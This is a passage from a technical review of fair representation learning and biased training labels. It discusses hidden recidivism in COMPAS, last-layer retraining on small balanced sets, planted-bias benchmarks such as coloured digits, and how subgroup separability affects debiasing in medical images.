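The true miss rate therefore lies between 12 and 52 per cent. If we also assume that the doctors missed ill women at random, regardless of their signs, then the model misses the same share of hidden cases as of recorded ones, and its true miss rate is 20 per cent.

In their main analysis, Fogliato and colleagues assume that nobody was arrested for a crime they did not commit, and that the records for Black defendants are complete. They call both assumptions implausible but make them to keep the explanation simple. The analysis can also be read without the second assumption, as measuring only the *additional* hidden recidivism among white defendants, and they show how to drop that assumption.

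Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to the COMPAS risk score, the commercial prediction tool that the dataset is named after. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Critics replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate. Fogliato and colleagues also found it calibrated when they tested it on the arrest records. But the tool would fail that test if only 20 white defendants, all with a score of 8 out of 10, had reoffended without being rearrested. When they limited how many of these hidden reoffenders could share one score, the number needed rose to 30.

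Fogliato and colleagues tested the common defence that the tool's unequal error rates merely reflect different rates of reoffending. They set α to 0.12, which makes the true rates of reoffending equal, and found that the gaps in error rates grew for most ways of distributing the hidden recidivists.

A tool that seems unfair may also turn out to be fair once hidden cases are counted. A score that Fogliato and colleagues built from Pennsylvania sentencing data seemed to overestimate the risk for white offenders, but it would be calibrated if 6.9 per cent of the white offenders who committed new crimes had avoided arrest.

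A reader still has to judge how much hidden crime is plausible, and the ranges are wide without further assumptions. The tool's AUC for white defendants was about 0.69 on the arrest records, but at α = 0.12 the true value could be from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.84.

The same approach works for comparing FRL with ERM, although Fogliato and colleagues don't do this. On the women's records, the sex-blind model is right 680 times and ERM 700 times. If the doctors overlooked an ill woman and only the sex-blind model flags her, correcting her record turns one of that model's apparent mistakes into a correct answer and one of ERM's apparent correct answers into a mistake. Each overlooked woman with slight signs adds one mistake to both models' totals. So if 11 of the 260 women with marked signs and a record of "no disease" are really ill, the sex-blind model is better. The hospital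 would need to be very sure of its records to conclude from this test that ERM was better.

### Looking for traces of bias

Other researchers try to detect bias directly. Ceccon and colleagues first measured which kinds do the most harm. They altered the training data in seven datasets and tested ordinary models on unaltered records. In one experiment they removed members of the disadvantaged group at random, and in another they changed some of the group's positive labels to negative. The table shows the gap in true positive rates between the groups.

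| Dataset and attribute | Unaltered | Whole group removed | 20% of positives changed | All positives changed | AUC for guessing the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime in US communities, race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
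| Folktables (recent census data), race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German Credit, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, skin tone | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing a group from the training data usually had little effect, but label bias often had a large one, especially where other features revealed the group. On COMPAS and Folktables, where the group is harder to guess, even changing every positive label had no significant effect on the gap.

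Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that when 20 per cent of a group's positive labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out of training. This finding is weaker. Leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight cases, but the difference was larger than its standard deviation only for marital status in the Adult dataset.

They say their test sets are unbiased only in the narrow sense of being random samples of the original data, without the bias they added. The arrests in COMPAS therefore count as correct labels. The experiment measures the effect of the added bias, while the original bias remains unknown.

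Ceccon and colleagues then propose a Data Bias Profile, a set of measurements for data whose bias is unknown. It records how much the groups differ in size, how well other features predict the sensitive attribute, and how much better a model separates positive from negative cases in one group than in the other. The last is meant to detect label bias, since wrong labels make a group's positives and negatives harder to tell apart. When they added label bias, this measure rose on nearly every dataset, though barely on COMPAS.

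In the two-explanation archive, ranking patients by their signs gives an AUC of 0.80 for the men and 0.71 for the women on the recorded labels. Either missed diagnoses or harder-to-read X-rays could produce this gap, so finding it in real records would not show which explanation is correct. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from data that correctly reflect differences between groups, and they set no threshold above which a score indicates bias.

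Parikh and colleagues study models that outline objects in images, and look for individual errors in the human outlines. They train a model on part of the data, apply it to the rest, and mark each pixel where the model confidently disagrees with the human outline. They then compare the amount of disagreement for each group, and check whether the human outlines tend to be too large or too small.

They tested the audit by shrinking some of the women's outlines in their photographs of faces. The rate of suspected errors for women was 3.1 per cent with no outlines shrunk, 9.3 per cent with a quarter shrunk, and 15.0 per cent with half shrunk. The men's rate stayed around 3 per cent, and the audit correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small.

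When Parikh and colleagues shrank every woman's outline, the warning became weaker because the model had learned to predict small outlines for women, and its predictions no longer differed from the shrunken ones. This kind of audit needs enough correct labels in the affected group for the model to learn from, so it can fail when bias is most severe.

It can also flag a problem for other reasons. In a collection of skin images, the suspected error rate was 13.9 per cent for lighter skin and 27.2 per cent for darker skin before the researchers added any bias. The annotators may have been less careful with darker skin, or the edges of the lesions may be harder to see on it. For another skin dataset with only one outline per image, Parikh and colleagues say they can't attribute the differences they found to label error alone.

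Their method for correcting the bias requires still more knowledge. The model learns each group's style of outline, then draws everyone's outlines in the style of a reference group whose labels are cleaner. When all the women's outlines were shrunk, ordinary training left a gap of 21.0 points between the sexes, measured on the correct outlines. The method reduced the gap to 8.9 points when the researchers specified men as the reference group, but only to 16.1 points when the reference group was selected automatically, by picking the group the model fit more easily early in training.

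However, labels can be easy to fit either because the images are clear or because the annotators made the same mistake every time. Parikh and colleagues therefore recommend that an expert inspect the labels before anyone chooses a reference group. In the hospital's archive, the men are the right reference group if the doctors overlooked ill women. But if the labels are right, applying the men's rule to women would wrongly classify some healthy women with marked signs as ill.

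## Whether unbiased data would make the method unnecessary

The hospital could pay specialists to reread a random sample of its X-rays. But then, as Jones and colleagues remark of anyone with unbiased data, it could train on the corrected records and would not need FRL. The remark combines three claims:

- The corrected records would be enough to train good software.
- Ordinary software, trained on them by ERM, would outperform FRL trained on the archive.
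- The corrected records are therefore no use as a test set.

The claim about the test set doesn't follow from the other two. Developers could train on any labelled test set, but they hold some records back to measure how often their software is wrong, and the hospital would want to know this for ERM software too. The remark is a stronger objection to FRL itself, because if the hospital could always do better by training on the corrected records, it would gain nothing from learning that FRL beats ERM on the archive.

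### How many patients a test needs

Testing usually takes far fewer records than training. If software is right for a share p of n patients, the 95 per cent interval around its accuracy is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 80 per cent accuracy, 400 patients give an interval of about ±4 points and 1,600 give about ±2. The hospital needs an accuracy figure for each sex, so it would have to pay for 800 or 3,200 rereadings. By comparison, the standard training set for recognising blond hair in the CelebA photographs has 162,770 images.

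Some estimates require more patients. With 400 men and 400 women, the gap between their accuracies is uncertain by about ±5.5 points, because both accuracies contribute error. A true positive rate depends only on the patients who are ill. If 30 per cent of the 400 women are ill, a true positive rate of 80 per cent is based on 120 women and is uncertain by about ±7 points. Reducing that uncertainty to ±4 points would require about 1,300 women in total.

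Comparing two models on the same patients takes fewer patients, because those whom both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. If exactly one of the models is right for 10 per cent of the 400 women, the difference in accuracy is uncertain by about ±3 percentage points.

So the hospital might have too few corrected records to train a deep network and still have enough to find out whether FRL works.

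### What a few hundred examples can do for training

However, the hospital doesn't need to train a whole network on those records. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first trained a network by ERM on all the biased data. They then kept the network's features unchanged and replaced only the last layer, which weights and combines those features to make a prediction. They fitted the new layer on a small balanced set.

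In a balanced set, every combination of label and misleading attribute is equally common. Waterbirds, one of the datasets, consists of birds pasted onto landscape backgrounds. In about 95 per cent of the training images the background matches the bird, with waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, so an ERM network learns to rely on the background. The balanced set has as many waterbirds over land as over water, and likewise for landbirds.

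In CelebA, very few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to determine whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the misleading clue. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the misleading clue is any mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The worst group is the combination of label and attribute on which a model is least accurate. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so it approximates a score on biased data. The sizes come from group counts that *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) lists for the same datasets.

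| Dataset | Training examples | Balanced set | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, retrained | Average, ERM | Average, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 532 | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 728 | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 3,678 | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | groups overlap | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

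On CelebA, a balanced set less than half a per cent the size of the training set nearly doubled accuracy for the worst group. Kirichenko and colleagues averaged ten last layers, each fitted to a different random draw, so they used more images of the common groups than the table shows, but never more than 182 images of blond men. The gain in accuracy is far too large to be chance, but small differences between methods on this dataset could be. Its test set has only 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 88 per cent for them is uncertain by about ±5 points.

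So few examples were enough because the network had already learned to recognise the birds, and the problem was that its last layer gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on images in which bird and landscape always matched. It got only 38.4 per cent of the worst group right on the ordinary test images, but 94 per cent when they replaced the landscapes with plain grey.

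The hospital's ERM model may need a similarly small repair. It has learned which findings matter, but it estimates a 45 per cent chance of illness for women with certain findings when 60 per cent of them are ill. If specialists reread the X-rays of 25 such women, there is about a 15 per cent chance that they find fewer than half to be ill, and the model would then still miss the women who are. With 100 women, that chance falls to about 2 per cent.

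Networks did worse when trained on the balanced sets without the biased data. On Waterbirds, a network trained from scratch on the balanced set classified only 35.6 per cent of the worst group correctly, less than half the ERM figure. On CelebA the result was 77.8 per cent. Starting from a network pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs raised these figures to 89.3 and 84.4 per cent, still below the results of retraining the last layer. An unbiased dataset can therefore be large enough to correct a network trained on biased data even when it is too small to train one from scratch.

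Hill and colleagues asked why retraining works. They varied the small groups from 5 to 100 per cent of the size of the large ones, both in the original training data and in the data used to retrain the last layer. Retraining brought significant gains only when the retraining data was better balanced than the original data. Holding out part of the same biased data for retraining did not reliably help.

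Some published methods seem to manage without a balanced set, but Hill and colleagues conclude that they balance the groups indirectly. One of them, automatic feature reweighting, gives extra weight to examples that the first model got wrong. Among examples with the same label,

weight ∝ exp(−γ × probability the model gave to the recorded label)

where γ sets how strong the effect is. A waterbird over land gets more weight this way, which is the intention. In the hospital's archive, so would a woman with obvious disease whom the doctors recorded as healthy, and the new last layer would learn from her wrong label.

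The main reason for caution about applying these results to the hospital is that its recorded diagnoses miss some women who are ill. In all four datasets the researchers take the labels as given, so they can build a balanced set by counting. If the hospital balanced its archive by sex and recorded diagnosis, the missed women would still be labelled healthy, so the specialists would need to check the diagnoses first. Medical images may also be a harder case. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on realistic medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to misleading features.

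Still, the objection that testing needs less data than training is now much weaker. A rough test takes 800 rereadings, more than the 532 images used to repair the Waterbirds network. The hospital could even use each record for both purposes by dividing the 800 into five parts, retraining on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been used for testing.

With unlimited corrected records, FRL could not outperform the repaired ERM model, because no constraint improves on the best unconstrained predictor for data like its training data. With only a few hundred, FRL might do better, but Kirichenko and colleagues did not test it. They did test group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group and needs the attribute of every training example. Group DRO scored higher than last-layer retraining on two of the datasets and lower on the other two. This makes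 it doubtful that special training of the features adds much once a balanced set is available, but FRL trains the features differently, so the result may not apply to it.

A researcher could settle this by retraining the last layers of an ERM model and an FRL model on the same corrected records, then testing both on other corrected records. If the dataset had both a biased and a fair label for each person, the researcher could also compare these models with one trained only on fair labels.

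### Benchmarks for hospitals without unbiased data

The people who need the software may not have unbiased data of their own. A research group could build one unbiased test set at great expense, and other hospitals could then adopt whichever method did best on it. Doctors similarly rely on drug trials to treat patients who never took part in one.

However, if the other hospitals want to detect the same disease in similar patients, the research group could give them its corrected records, or software trained on them. The benchmark is more useful to hospitals with a different target disease, scanner or patient population, but its results are also less certain to hold there.

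A small change in how the data arise can be enough to overturn a result. Federici, Tomioka and Forré, in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021), experimented with handwritten digits in two colours. The training data came from several environments, which play the part of the sensitive attribute. Colour predicted the label well in training but misled in the test data. They compared several rules for the features, including these:

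- Independence: the features contain no information about the environment, as in basic FRL.
- Separation: the features contain no information about the environment among examples with the same label, as in the variant of FRL that yields equalised odds.
- Sufficiency: the same features imply the same probability of each label in every environment.

On the original dataset, separation and sufficiency both reduced the test error. Federici and colleagues then made some digits more common in some environments. Sufficiency still worked, but separation stopped working and independence did not help either, because the digit was now linked to the environment and a network could not remove information about one without losing information about the other. When they instead made some labels more common in some environments, no features could satisfy sufficiency, and only separation corrected the predictions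 without discarding all the information in the image. However, an adversarial network designed to enforce separation had difficulty doing so because its training was unstable.

These are toy images with an extreme bias, but each change added a single dependency that could easily differ between two hospitals. For a benchmark result to carry over, the kind of bias would have to be similar, and probably its size. The patient's sex and the disease would also have to be about as easy to detect in the images. Jones and colleagues found in their own experiments that the benefit of FRL varied with both the kind of bias and how easily a model could predict the sensitive attribute.

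The hospital can measure how well its X-rays reveal sex, but it can't tell from the archive which kind of bias its data has. A benchmark could cover several kinds. If FRL beat ERM under every kind the hospital considered plausible, the hospital would not need to know which kind it had.

If FRL did better than other methods under some kinds of bias and worse under others, the hospital would still have to reread some X-rays to find out which kind it had, though perhaps very few. Ten rereadings were enough to distinguish the two explanations in the earlier archive example. Ten is far too few to retrain a last layer, so the hospital might reasonably choose FRL based on someone else's benchmark.

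### Choosing the adversary's strength

Before using FRL, the hospital would have to decide how much weight to give the adversary. The usual way is to train a model at each of several adversary weights and keep the one that does best on held-out validation data. If those data come from the archive, the hospital will probably select a weight of zero, which is ERM, because the ERM model matches the recorded labels better even when the sex-blind model is right about more patients.

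Federici and colleagues prove that some such conflict is unavoidable. Applied to the archive and a set of corrected records, their result is that for every model

error on archive + error on corrected records ≥ I(label; source | image) / (1 − α)

Error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. I(label; source | image) is the information about an image's label gained from knowing which of the two sources the image came from, and α is the smaller source's share of all the records. If the same image has different label probabilities in the two sources, the right-hand side is above zero. A model tuned to fit the archive perfectly must then be wrong about the corrected records.

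The table of last-layer results shows that a researcher who chose by average accuracy on the training mix would have wrongly picked the ERM network over the repaired one on all four datasets. When Kirichenko and colleagues changed the learning rate, batch size and other ordinary settings of their ERM network on Waterbirds, its accuracy on the worst group ranged from 24.1 to 76.5 per cent, while its average stayed between 94.4 and 98.1 per cent.

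Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raised the problem in 2020 for domain generalisation, the study of models that must work on data from new sources. Federici and colleagues cite that work as showing that the success of the most common methods depends heavily on how researchers tune them. Kirichenko and colleagues add that nearly all methods against misleading correlations use validation data with group labels for tuning, even when they don't need such labels for training. They advise anyone who has such data to train on it as well.

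That advice applies to FRL. A study that tunes FRL's adversary on unbiased records uses data that a hospital may not have. If the study's ERM baseline does not use those records too, the comparison favours FRL. An ERM model with its last layer retrained on the same records is a fairer baseline.

Jones and colleagues used a rule that needs no correct diagnoses, keeping only settings at which the adversary's accuracy was no higher than roughly the subgroups' share of the data, so that it did little better than guessing. They then used the same group of settings for every dataset, as a hospital would if it copied them from a benchmark. The rule ensures that the network does not ignore the adversary, but it can't show whether hiding the patient's sex improves diagnosis. They also chose among the settings by performance, but did not specify whether the labels they used for this were biased.

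Other researchers try to replace the clean data with a model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection*, adapt a method that picks the most useful records at each step of training. In simplified form, it prefers records with a high value of

loss of the model in training − α × loss of a reference model

where α is now a setting between 0 and 1, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the recorded label. Suppose the doctors recorded an obviously ill woman as healthy. The model in training gives that label a probability of 20 per cent and the reference model gives it 10, so with α = 1 the score is 1.6 − 2.3 = −0.7, and the method passes over her. For a correctly diagnosed woman, with probabilities of 45 and 90 per cent, the score is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the method trains on her.

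In the earlier version, the reference model learns from a clean held-out set. Zhang, Li and colleagues instead use a pretrained model that wasn't trained on the task. They acknowledge that this model may be biased, and correct for that by also scoring its predictions against labels drawn from the other group. But their derivation assumes a fair world in which group membership is unrelated to a person's features, which they call an idealised condition. This assumption can't hold for chest X-rays, because they reveal the patient's sex. The method spares the hospital the cost of clean data, but the hospital would need clean data to check the assumption. The method also has settings to choose, including α.

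Jones and colleagues' remark is best read as raising the standard that FRL must meet. A hospital that can test FRL on its own patients can probably also use some of those records to repair an ordinary model, so FRL is worth adopting there only if it outperforms the repaired model. The remark does not apply to a hospital with no corrected records, or with only the few needed to identify its bias. That hospital has to rely on other people's tests, which require an unbiased test set.

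## Experiments that add bias to data on purpose

The most common way to get a biased training set and an unbiased test set is to take a dataset, assume it is unbiased, and add bias to only the training part. Kim and colleagues call this planting a bias, and Legast and colleagues did it by lowering male students' grades. The experimenter knows the kind and size of the bias, and also has the unbiased training data but deliberately keeps it from the model.

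Some of these experiments use artificial tasks, such as classifying handwritten digits, in which a colour represents the sensitive attribute. Others add bias to records of real people. The labels in an artificial task are reliable because it is easy to tell which digit is which, but the results may not carry over to patients.

### Coloured digits

Kim and colleagues started from MNIST, a standard set of greyscale handwritten digits, and assigned one colour to each of the ten digits. They drew the colour of each training image from a normal distribution centred on its digit's colour, so all the zeros, for example, were reddish. For each test image, they picked one of the ten colours at random. They repeated this with seven variances from 0.02 to 0.05. A smaller variance makes the bias stronger because the colours of different digits overlap less.

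A network can do well on such training data by using the colour and ignoring the shape. When Kim and colleagues recoloured the test images in a single colour, the ordinary network tended to classify them as the digit that had that colour in training. Their network, trained to hide colour, beat the ordinary one at all seven strengths of bias and did about as well as a network given only greyscale images.

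The coloured digits became a common benchmark. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (2020) uses the same set-up but a different method to estimate how much the features reveal about colour. In *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (2020), a new adversarial method was the most accurate at all seven bias strengths, and its lead was largest when the bias was strongest.

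*EnD* (Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto, 2021) used a version with coloured backgrounds. Each digit had its own background colour in 99 to 99.9 per cent of training images, but in only 10 per cent of test images, the rate expected by chance with ten colours. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Training images with the digit's own colour | Ordinary network | EnD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
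| 99.0% | 89.1 | 96.0 | 6.9 |
| 99.5% | 72.1 | 93.9 | 21.8 |
| 99.7% | 33.4 | 83.7 | 50.3 |
| 99.9% | 10.4 | 52.3 | 41.9 |

At the strongest bias, the ordinary network did no better than one that looked only at the background would have. The gain from EnD ranged from 7 to 50 points, although only the share of exceptions to the bias changed, from 1 in 100 images to 1 in 1,000.

EnD adds a two-term penalty to the training loss instead of using an adversary. The first term pushes apart the features of images that share a background colour, and the second pulls together the features of images that show the same digit on different colours. When 99.7 per cent of the colours matched the digit, the first term alone raised accuracy from 33.4 to 45.7 per cent, and the second alone raised it to 75.4 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the second term, which relies on the digit labels,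 and in this experiment those were always right. In a hospital's archive, the same term would pull the features of a woman with a missed diagnosis towards those of healthy men, because she would be labelled healthy too.

### From digits to faces

The gains were smaller when Kim and colleagues used photographs of faces. They built two training sets from a collection of celebrity photographs. One contained only women under 30 and men aged 40 or over, and the other contained only men under 30 and women aged 40 or over. The task was to recognise gender without relying on age. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

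| Training set | Tested on | Ordinary network | Network trained to hide age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young women, older men | General test set | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| Young women, older men | The opposite training set | 59.9 | 68.0 |
| Young men, older women | General test set | 69.8 | 74.5 |
| Young men, older women | The opposite training set | 57.8 | 64.2 |

Kim and colleagues explain that colour has nothing to do with a digit's shape, so a network can discard colour without losing information about the shape. Age and gender, however, both affect how a face looks, so removing traces of one may remove traces of the other. They conclude that anyone who wants to remove a bias must first understand it.

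The general test set was also biased. It was a random fifth of the photographs, and among the rest, 36,004 showed young women or older men and 16,800 showed older women or young men. About 68 per cent of the test faces therefore probably fitted the first pattern. A network that predicted gender from age alone would score about 68 per cent after training on that pattern and 32 per cent after training on the other. This helps explain why the ordinary network did much better on the general test set in the first row than in the third. The opposite training sets are also biased, since they reverse the link between age and gender.

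### Photographs with and without colour

Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, found that hiding the attribute, here whether a photograph is in colour or grey, could worsen results. They used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training photographs for each of ten kinds of object. They turned 5 per cent of the photographs grey for five kinds and 95 per cent for the other five. The resulting benchmark, called CIFAR-10S or CIFAR-S, has a test set that contains each test photograph once in colour and once in grey.

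An ordinary network trained on the skewed photographs scored 89.0 per cent on the colour half of the test set, while a network trained only on grey photographs scored 93.0 per cent. The skew therefore lowered accuracy on colour photographs more than training on colour photographs raised it. The next table gives average accuracy over both halves for the main methods that Wang and colleagues compared.

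| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5% |
| Showing the rare combinations more often | 89.1% |
| Adversary, with features trained to make it unsure | 83.8% |
| Adversary, with its training signal reversed | 84.1% |
| Predicting object and colour together, then correcting for the skew | 90.3% |
| Separate classifiers for colour and grey on shared features, with their scores added | 92.0% |

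Both adversarial methods did worse than ordinary training. The best method did the opposite of FRL by giving the network the attribute and learning a separate rule for each group.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained a network on colour photographs alone, so it had no skew to learn. A simple classifier could still use the network's features to tell colour photographs from grey ones 82 per cent of the time. Features that are good for recognising objects seem to contain this information, so removing it damages them. Adversarial training also did not remove all of this information. A new classifier could recognise grey photographs from the features 99.0 per cent of the time before adversarial training and 78.2 per cent after it, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

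Jones and colleagues cite the results on digits and photographs as contradictory, and suggest that the structure of the data determines whether FRL works. The kind of bias does not seem to explain the contrast, because both datasets had a prevalence disparity, with some classes more common in some colours. A likelier explanation is that colour helps to identify what is in a photograph but not which digit is shown. The digits also left more room for improvement, since the ordinary network did no better than chance under the strongest bias.

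Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy between grey photographs and gender "wears thin". A simple formula can turn a photograph grey, but gender shows in a picture in far more complicated ways.

### Balanced test sets

Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, trained about 3,000 models to find where FRL fails. They compared two ordinary networks with seven versions of three FRL methods. In their artificial task, the model classified digits as even or odd, and the sensitive attribute was the background colour, blue or red. In the training data, blue appeared behind 10 per cent of even digits and 90 per cent of odd ones, or 1 and 99 per cent in a more biased version. In the test set, blue appeared behind half of the even digits and half of the odd ones.

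Accuracy and fairness fell in all the models as the link grew stronger. The link reduced both more than a shortage of blue images did, even when blue images made up only 0.1 per cent of the training data. Reddy and colleagues then trained new classifiers to predict the background from the features the models had learned. The FRL models' features often contained more information about the background than those of the ordinary networks. The researchers suspect that FRL made predictions fairer mainly because its loss functions give the groups balanced weight.

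In another version, the position of a small box in the image matched the label 90 per cent of the time, but the methods were set to hide only the background. Accuracy fell, while the fairness scores, which compared images with blue and red backgrounds, showed no clear trend. A hospital could have the same problem if it hid patients' sex while its doctors' errors depended on age.

Reddy and colleagues also used the Adult census records, where they could not add bias as freely. They chose the age cut-off so that the disadvantaged group made up 6 per cent of high earners and 36 per cent of low earners in the training data. They tested on a subset with equal numbers of people in every combination of age group and income. This removes the link between age and income from the test set but can't correct wrong labels.

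For each measure, they reported the settings that did best on the test set, which favoured every method. A method's best accuracy and best fairness score could come from different models, so a user might not be able to get both from a single model.

### A reversed test set

In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained models to recognise toxic comments, using real comments from news sites. The sensitive attribute was whether a comment was about a certain group, such as Muslims. They tested invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which learns features from which the same classifier is best in every training environment, without trying to hide the attribute. This is much like the sufficiency rule that Federici and colleagues tested on digits.

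Half the comments in each environment were toxic and half were about the group. In the two training environments, 80 and 90 per cent of comments fitted the pattern that comments about the group are toxic and others are not. In the test set, only 10 per cent did. Half the comments would fit the pattern in unbiased data, so the test set has a strong bias in the other direction, although Adragna and colleagues describe their aim as testing on unbiased data.

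The difference matters because a reversed test exaggerates the advantage of ignoring the attribute. If a share p of comments breaks the pattern, a model's accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy on comments that fit + p × accuracy on comments that break it

This is linear in p, so we can estimate the value at p = 0.5 from the accuracies Adragna and colleagues report at p = 0.15, the average of their training environments, and at p = 0.9. The last two columns of the table contain these estimates, which are not in the paper. All figures are percentages.

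| Comments about | ERM, reversed test | IRM, reversed test | ERM, unbiased (estimate) | IRM, unbiased (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 48.2 | 58.1 | 68.0 | 70.1 |
| Muslims | 48.6 | 57.0 | 67.9 | 69.9 |
| LGBTQ people | 55.7 | 60.5 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| Neurodiverse people | 63.0 | 62.5 | 73.7 | 72.0 |

On the reversed test, IRM leads by up to 10 points. On unbiased comments, it would probably lead by about 2 points for two groups and trail slightly for the others. Even these estimates may overstate IRM's advantage, because Adragna and colleagues used the reversed test data to choose both methods' settings.

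IRM had apparently learned to judge comments largely by their length. When Adragna and colleagues represented each comment by the sum of its word vectors, IRM scored 62.3 per cent on the reversed test. When they used the average, which hides the comment's length, the score fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Length was a stable clue on these news sites, but they warn that it might not work on Twitter, which limits the length of comments.

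### Subgroup separability

Medical images differ greatly in how much they reveal about a patient. Jones and colleagues call this property subgroup separability, meaning how easily a model can predict the sensitive attribute from the input. They measured it by training classifiers to recognise the group and recording their AUC. Jones and Glocker list the results for eleven pairs of a dataset and an attribute:

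| Dataset | Images | Sex | Age (under 60, or 60 and over) | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | Back of the eye | 0.64 | 0.81 | |
| HAM10000 | Skin lesions | 0.72 | 0.80 | |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin conditions | | | 0.89 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| MIMIC | Chest X-rays | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The harm from biased labels depends partly on separability, which is how well a model can predict a patient's group from their image. Jones and colleagues (2023) labelled a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy in the training data. For each pair of dataset and group attribute, they trained ten models on these labels and ten on the original ones, then tested all of them on unaltered data. They found no significant loss of accuracy where the AUC for predicting the group was below 0.9. Above that, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability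 rose, while the other group was mostly unharmed.

The weighted sum in the opening example predicts this, because a model that can't tell women from men has to use one rule for both. Ceccon and colleagues' results with altered labels follow the same pattern.

If low separability already protects ERM, FRL has little to repair there. It should help most where the image gives the group away.

### Three kinds of bias in medical images

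Jones and colleagues tested this in 2024, using the same eleven pairs. The task was always to distinguish patients with any disease from those without. They treated the unaltered data as unbiased and made three biased versions of each training set, each time altering the data for half of the ill patients in one group. That group was women, non-white patients, patients aged 60 or over, or patients with darker skin.

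| Disparity | What happened to half of the group's ill patients |
|---|---|
| Presentation | Their images became less sharp |
| Prevalence | They disappeared from the dataset |
| Annotation | Their label became "healthy" |

(The paper's appendix lists the wrong labels under "prevalence" as well, apparently by mistake.)

They compared ERM with the adversarial method of Kim and colleagues and with a variant that hides the attribute only among patients with the same label. They ran each of the three methods on eleven pairs and four versions of the data, with five random starting points each, for a total of 660 training runs. For each group, they report FRL's accuracy minus ERM's, always on unaltered test images.

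When the training data was an unaltered random split, FRL performed the same as ERM or worse for both groups on every pair. It fell furthest behind ERM where separability was lowest. Jones and colleagues suggest that when the attribute is hard to detect, the features that encode it may be entangled with those that indicate disease, so using an adversary to remove the attribute also damages the disease features.

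Their theory doesn't quite predict these losses. If the data were unbiased and ERM used only the information it needed, FRL would have had nothing to remove and the two methods should have performed equally well. Either hiding the attribute hurts performance in a way the theory leaves out, or the unaltered data were biased.

With biased training data, FRL beat ERM only for presentation disparities on pairs with high separability, where it raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group. It gave little benefit when ill patients were missing or mislabelled, and it substantially worsened performance for both groups where separability was low. The variant that hides the attribute within each label showed the same trends.

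Jones and colleagues then combined the three kinds of bias and compared FRL's advantage with separability across the pairs. They used Kendall's τ, which measures how consistently two quantities rise together, and found a statistically significant association. Jones and Glocker, two of the same authors, presented this result again in 2025, with three random starting points instead of five. The 2025 version summarizes the same experiment, so it adds no independent evidence.

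### Other explanations for the medical results

All six pairs with an AUC above 0.9 are chest X-rays, and all five pairs below 0.9 are skin or eye images. FRL may therefore do better on chest X-rays for some reason other than separability. The datasets also differ in size. PAPILA needed training batches of 32 images while the others used 256, presumably because it is small, and adversarial training may be less stable with so few examples. The eleven pairs also come from only five datasets, so they are not independent tests.

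An experimenter could settle this by changing separability within a single dataset. For example, they could add a small mark to the skin images of some or all women, in both the training and test sets, to make sex easier to detect without changing the lesions. If FRL's advantage grew with the share of marked images, separability would be the cause.

The success with blurred images may also depend on how Jones and colleagues introduced the bias. In the training data, only ill members of one group had blurred images, so blur indicated both the disease and the group. A network trained with ERM could use blur as a sign of disease and then miss ill patients in the test set whose images were sharp. An adversary trained to predict the group penalises the network for encoding blur, which the network can discard without losing useful information.

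The blurred images are probably an easier test for FRL than late diagnosis would be. In late diagnosis, Jones and colleagues' example of a presentation disparity, the signs that reveal the group are also signs of the illness. The celebrity faces posed a similar problem, and hiding the attribute helped much less there than with coloured digits.

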